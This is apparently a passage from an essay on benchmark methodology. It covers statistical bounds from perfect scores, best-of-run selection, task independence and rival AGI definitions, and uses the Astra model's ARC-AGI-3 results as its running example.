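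A comparison with people is easier to misread. R&D World reports that, in a run with OpenAI's adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful tester on 96% of the levels it completed, and averaged 51.7% fewer moves per level. Mistaking the 96% for a share of all levels makes little difference here, because Astra scored 98.6% in that run. But a system that completed only a third of the levels could get the same 96% even if most people would beat it.

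Choosing the best of several runs also weakens a comparison. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. A single run will usually score within a few points of 80%, but the best of ten runs will average about 86%. This practice is known as benchmaxxing. Live Science reports that Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, blamed it for the changing figures in OpenAI's launch material.

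One of those changes raised Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score from 98.6%, in a draft sent to journalists, to 99.9% on the published page. ARC Prize reports both runs, so OpenAI seems to have switched to the higher-scoring one. All six runs with the adapter scored above 96%, so the choice of run hardly affects what the result shows.

### What a perfect score says about new tasks

Suppose a system solves all of n tasks drawn at random from some source. If it fails on a share f of all the tasks in that source, its chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

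(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, while the logarithm of 1 − f is close to −f when f is small. With 300 tasks and no failures, the bound is 1%. A single failure raises it to about 1.6%. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% would require about 3,000 tasks without a failure.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that together justify inferring a system's expected performance on new items from its benchmark score. The test items must be independent of the system, which means developers must not have trained it on them. The items must also be independent draws from a single source, and there must be enough of them.

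A test designer can easily violate the condition that draws are independent. Suppose the designer makes 300 tasks by changing the names and numbers in ten templates. A system that has mastered the ten templates will pass all 300 tasks, so the test may provide little more evidence than ten tasks would. With ten tasks, the upper bound is about 26% rather than 1%.

For example, Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3, 99.9%, is an average of efficiency scores, but it implies that Astra finished all 55 semi-private games if they are about as long as the public ones. Zeng and colleagues count 183 levels in the 25 public games, or about seven per game. Missing the last level of a seven-level game costs at least 25 points, and Astra lost only about 5.5 points across all 55 games combined.

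With no failures in 55 games, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 5.5%. It applies to Astra with the adapter at high effort, playing more games of the kind these designers make. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the semi-private games and the 55 competition games as two parts of one private set, so the competition games are the closest we have to new games from the same source. But the bound is somewhat too favourable, because it comes from the best of six runs. The 98.6% run could have included one or two unfinished games. The designers also built the games by hand, so treating them as a random sample is an approximation.

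Even a small change in the source of test data can affect results. Researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a test in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs. The researchers who rebuilt the test attributed the drop to subtle differences in how they had collected the photographs, rather than to models having adapted too closely to the old test.

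The models' ranking stayed the same, however, which helps in choosing between two models but not much in comparing models with people. A model that was slightly ahead of people will fall behind them if a new set of tasks lowers its score by 12 points and leaves theirs unchanged.

### From a test to an ability

A high score on legal questions might show that a system reasons well about law, or only that it can answer legal questions when given the relevant text. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, uses a similar example to apply a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman: the same observations can fit rival generalisations that disagree about the next case. Adding a thousand questions of the same kind would not show which description is right. A tester would have to change the feature that separates the two descriptions, for example by making the system find the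 current law for itself.

Reynolds describes companies that made this mistake when they advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools retrieved real documents before answering. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

Hawkins suggests withholding a whole group of material from the training data instead of individual items. For example, a developer could remove everything written about a subject in one language, then ask the system to write a textbook on that subject in that language. Success would show that the system can transfer knowledge from one language to another. He also suggests simulating an office job in which the rules occasionally conflict, to check whether the system notices and asks for more information or refers the case to a manager. Passing either test would be better evidence of an ability than answering another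 batch of familiar questions, because a narrower skill would probably fail under the changed conditions.

Tests borrowed from psychology need a further check, because they may not measure the same thing in a machine as in a person. Reynolds cites a 2026 study that ranked language models by their scores on psychological tests made for people, then by their behaviour on corresponding tasks. The two rankings disagreed, and for sexism and racism, models that ranked higher on the tests tended to rank lower on the tasks. This shows that a test's long record with people is not enough to establish that it works for machines. It doesn't discredit the ability tests that Hendrycks and colleagues use, because tests of attitudes may be especially unreliable for machines.

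### Why no such bound exists for general ability

The 3/n formula requires tasks to be drawn at random from a source. No such source exists for the claim that a system matches humans in general, because nobody has a list of the tasks or an agreed rule for weighting them. Even if a system passed a million tests, the bound would apply only to the sources of those tests. Fletcher and Khan similarly treat matching humans in one field as evidence of specialised competence under well-defined conditions. They point out that nobody calls Google's search engine AGI, although it has recalled facts better than any person for at least a decade.

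Reynolds notes that good results in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning could mean that a system has general ability, or that it does well whenever tasks are short, the inputs don't change and the format is familiar. Adding more subjects in the same format would not show which explanation is right.

Correlations between subjects are stronger evidence. Reynolds cites a study of 591 models and 12 tests that found a strong general factor. But in another researcher's preliminary analysis of four benchmarks, one factor accounted for 92% of the variation between models in 2023–2024 and only 64% after reasoning models arrived. Four benchmarks are too few to show what pattern replaced it, but a pattern that changes this much between generations of models is a poor basis for predicting how the next generation will do on untested subjects.

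Narrowing a claim can make it testable. Fletcher and Khan describe the "Economic Turing Test" of Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent passes the test for a job if an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would say that "transformative AI" had arrived once AI could pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. Testers could draw jobs at random with those weights and calculate a margin of error. The result would support a useful claim about paid jobs as they stood when the testers made their list, but not the claim that AI matches humans in general.

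### What a failure can show

One robust failure is enough to refute the claim that a system can do every task a person can, but not the claim that it can do most of them. A failure is robust only if it recurs, the task is sound, and people succeed at it under comparable conditions.

It is harder to show that a system *cannot* do something. The 3/n formula also works in reverse, so a system that never succeeds in 100 independent attempts probably succeeds less than 3% of the time in that set-up. But a different harness might give a very different result. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings.

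Social scientists faced a similar problem in the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, when researchers submitted 160 models that tried to predict how children's lives would turn out, using surveys of more than 4,200 families. A score of 1 meant perfect prediction and 0 meant doing no better than guessing the average. The best models scored 0.19 for school grades and 0.23 for whether a household had suffered material hardship. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that before concluding that nobody can predict these outcomes, one would have to show that the models were diverse enough, the dataset was large enough and the surveys had measured the relevant facts.

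Claims about what an AI system can't do need similar support. Testers should try several harnesses, allow enough attempts and compute, and give the system all the information people get. It also helps if some testers want the system to succeed, since a critic may stop at the first failure.

A tester who tries twenty set-ups and reports only the best result can inflate a positive claim. Testers can avoid this by using one group of tasks to choose the set-up and a different group to measure the score they report.

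Negative claims also go out of date. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for those two models on the semi-private games. Those scores are still correct for the models and set-up tested, but a conclusion in May that AI could not learn such games was wrong by September, when Astra scored 62.7% even with the standard harness. A claim that a system can't do something should therefore include the model, the set-up and the date.

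### Which proposed tests Astra has taken

A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society compared it with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence and reported that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. The computer scientist Toby Walsh suggests in Information Age (2026) that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test.

Astra has direct results on ARC-AGI-3 and on tests of mathematics, computer use, programming and professional work. For some older proposals, the review's comparison table has only "prior GPT evidence", meaning results from earlier OpenAI models. These proposals include the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain from how they built it.

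The review adds that some proposed dimensions of intelligence have not been directly evaluated on Astra. The results it lists come from tasks done on a computer, so they do not show whether Astra could pass the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. They also do not show that Astra could pass Nilsson's Employment Test, which requires a machine to do entire human jobs.

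Relying on an earlier model's results means assuming that the newer model has kept the older one's abilities. Astra shows why this assumption needs checking. Live Science reports that Astra ranked well below GPT-5.6 Sol on a newer version of GDPval-AA, the test in which an AI judge compares models' professional work. Its results also got worse on tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

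The two models nevertheless tied on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Reynolds explains how an average can hide such changes. If scores on half the items in a test rise by 20 points and scores on the other half fall by 20, the average stays the same. When researchers added irrelevant text to the questions in one real dataset, a model's average typically changed by only 0.7 points, but its results on individual questions moved by nearly seven. Astra can reasonably be expected to do well in an imitation game, since GPT-4.5 did, but testing this would be easy and better than assuming it.

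Astra's results therefore support the claim that, with the adapter, it plays ARC-AGI-3 more efficiently than the median successful tester, and would probably do so on more games from the same designers. The claim that it learns new things in general as efficiently as people do needs evidence from very different tasks. Adding an older model's imitation game result and the proposed Navier–Stokes proof from an internal OpenAI model does not supply that evidence, even if every result is sound, because each comes from a different system. Reynolds argues that separate findings form a chain only if the system, the tasks and the conditions match where one finding is supposed to lead to the next.

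### One arrival claim under rival definitions

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, by J. E. Aguilera Briones, shows how much the final step from a result to a claim of AGI depends on the definition of AGI. The paper applies six positions on AGI to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Its evidence comes from sources published in 2024 and 2025.

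| What the position counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | AGI, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Replacing human workers | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Place on DeepMind's Levels of AGI | "Emerging", below the level of a competent general system |
| Matching an educated adult across all mental abilities | Not AGI, mainly because of gaps such as long-term memory |
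| Learning new skills efficiently | Not AGI, because the best 2025 competition entry solved only 24% of ARC-AGI-2 |
| Nothing, because no single definition is possible | No verdict |

The claim was justified only under the performance definition. It sounds stronger than it is because it uses the phrase "a well-educated adult," which also appears in the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. Their definition requires a system to match such an adult in every area, which is much harder than outperforming one on a selection of tasks.

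Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, worded the claim and did all the scoring, and he says independent evaluators still need to test whether they would reach the same results. He also wrote the performance definition, whereas the other measures come from published proposals. That definition scored low because it doesn't specify which tasks or which humans, but a defender could write a version that specifies both. The finding that different definitions lead to different verdicts is more secure, because readers can check it against the definitions without using his scores.

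By December 2026, the winning competition entry had scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, so the reason given for the negative verdict on learning no longer holds. The score does not justify a positive verdict either, because ARC Prize does not accept a high score as proof of AGI.

### Testing the weakest inference

Educational testing has a systematic way to handle such arguments, the argument-based approach developed by Michael Kane. Under this approach, validity is a property of a particular conclusion drawn from a test's scores, not of the test itself. The person making a claim states it precisely, lists the inferences that lead to it from the score, and tests the weakest one. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that if the evidence is too weak, the claim should be narrowed and the process repeated. They compare the inferences to the spans of a bridge, where one failed span can make the whole bridge useless.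 By the same reasoning, a second perfect run on ARC-AGI-3 would add very little to the case that Astra is AGI.

In Reynolds's example of a precise claim, a law firm could say that fewer than 3% of its reviewed memos on one type of employment question in Ontario will contain a serious error, rather than that a system's legal ability carries over to practice. By the 3/n rule, the firm could support the 3% claim with about 100 randomly chosen requests and no serious errors. Only the firm can draw that sample, because it has the requests. The result applies only to the version tested, so the firm also needs the developer to say when the model changes.

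The same method could be applied to the claim that Astra, with its adapter, learns unfamiliar software as efficiently as a typical adult. The evidence is its ARC-AGI-3 score, which is solid because ARC Prize ran the test. It is fairly safe to expect a similar score on more games from the same designers. The human comparison is also fairly safe, because the baseline leaves out people who failed and is therefore stricter than a typical adult's performance. The weakest inference is from games to software, which has menus, written instructions and mistakes that a user can't undo.

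Researchers could test this by commissioning several new programs, giving Astra and a random sample of adults the same tasks in them, and counting the steps each needs. If Astra did much worse than the adults, its supporters should limit the claim to games. If Astra kept up, researchers might next test whether it can learn as well from a colleague's explanations as from a screen.
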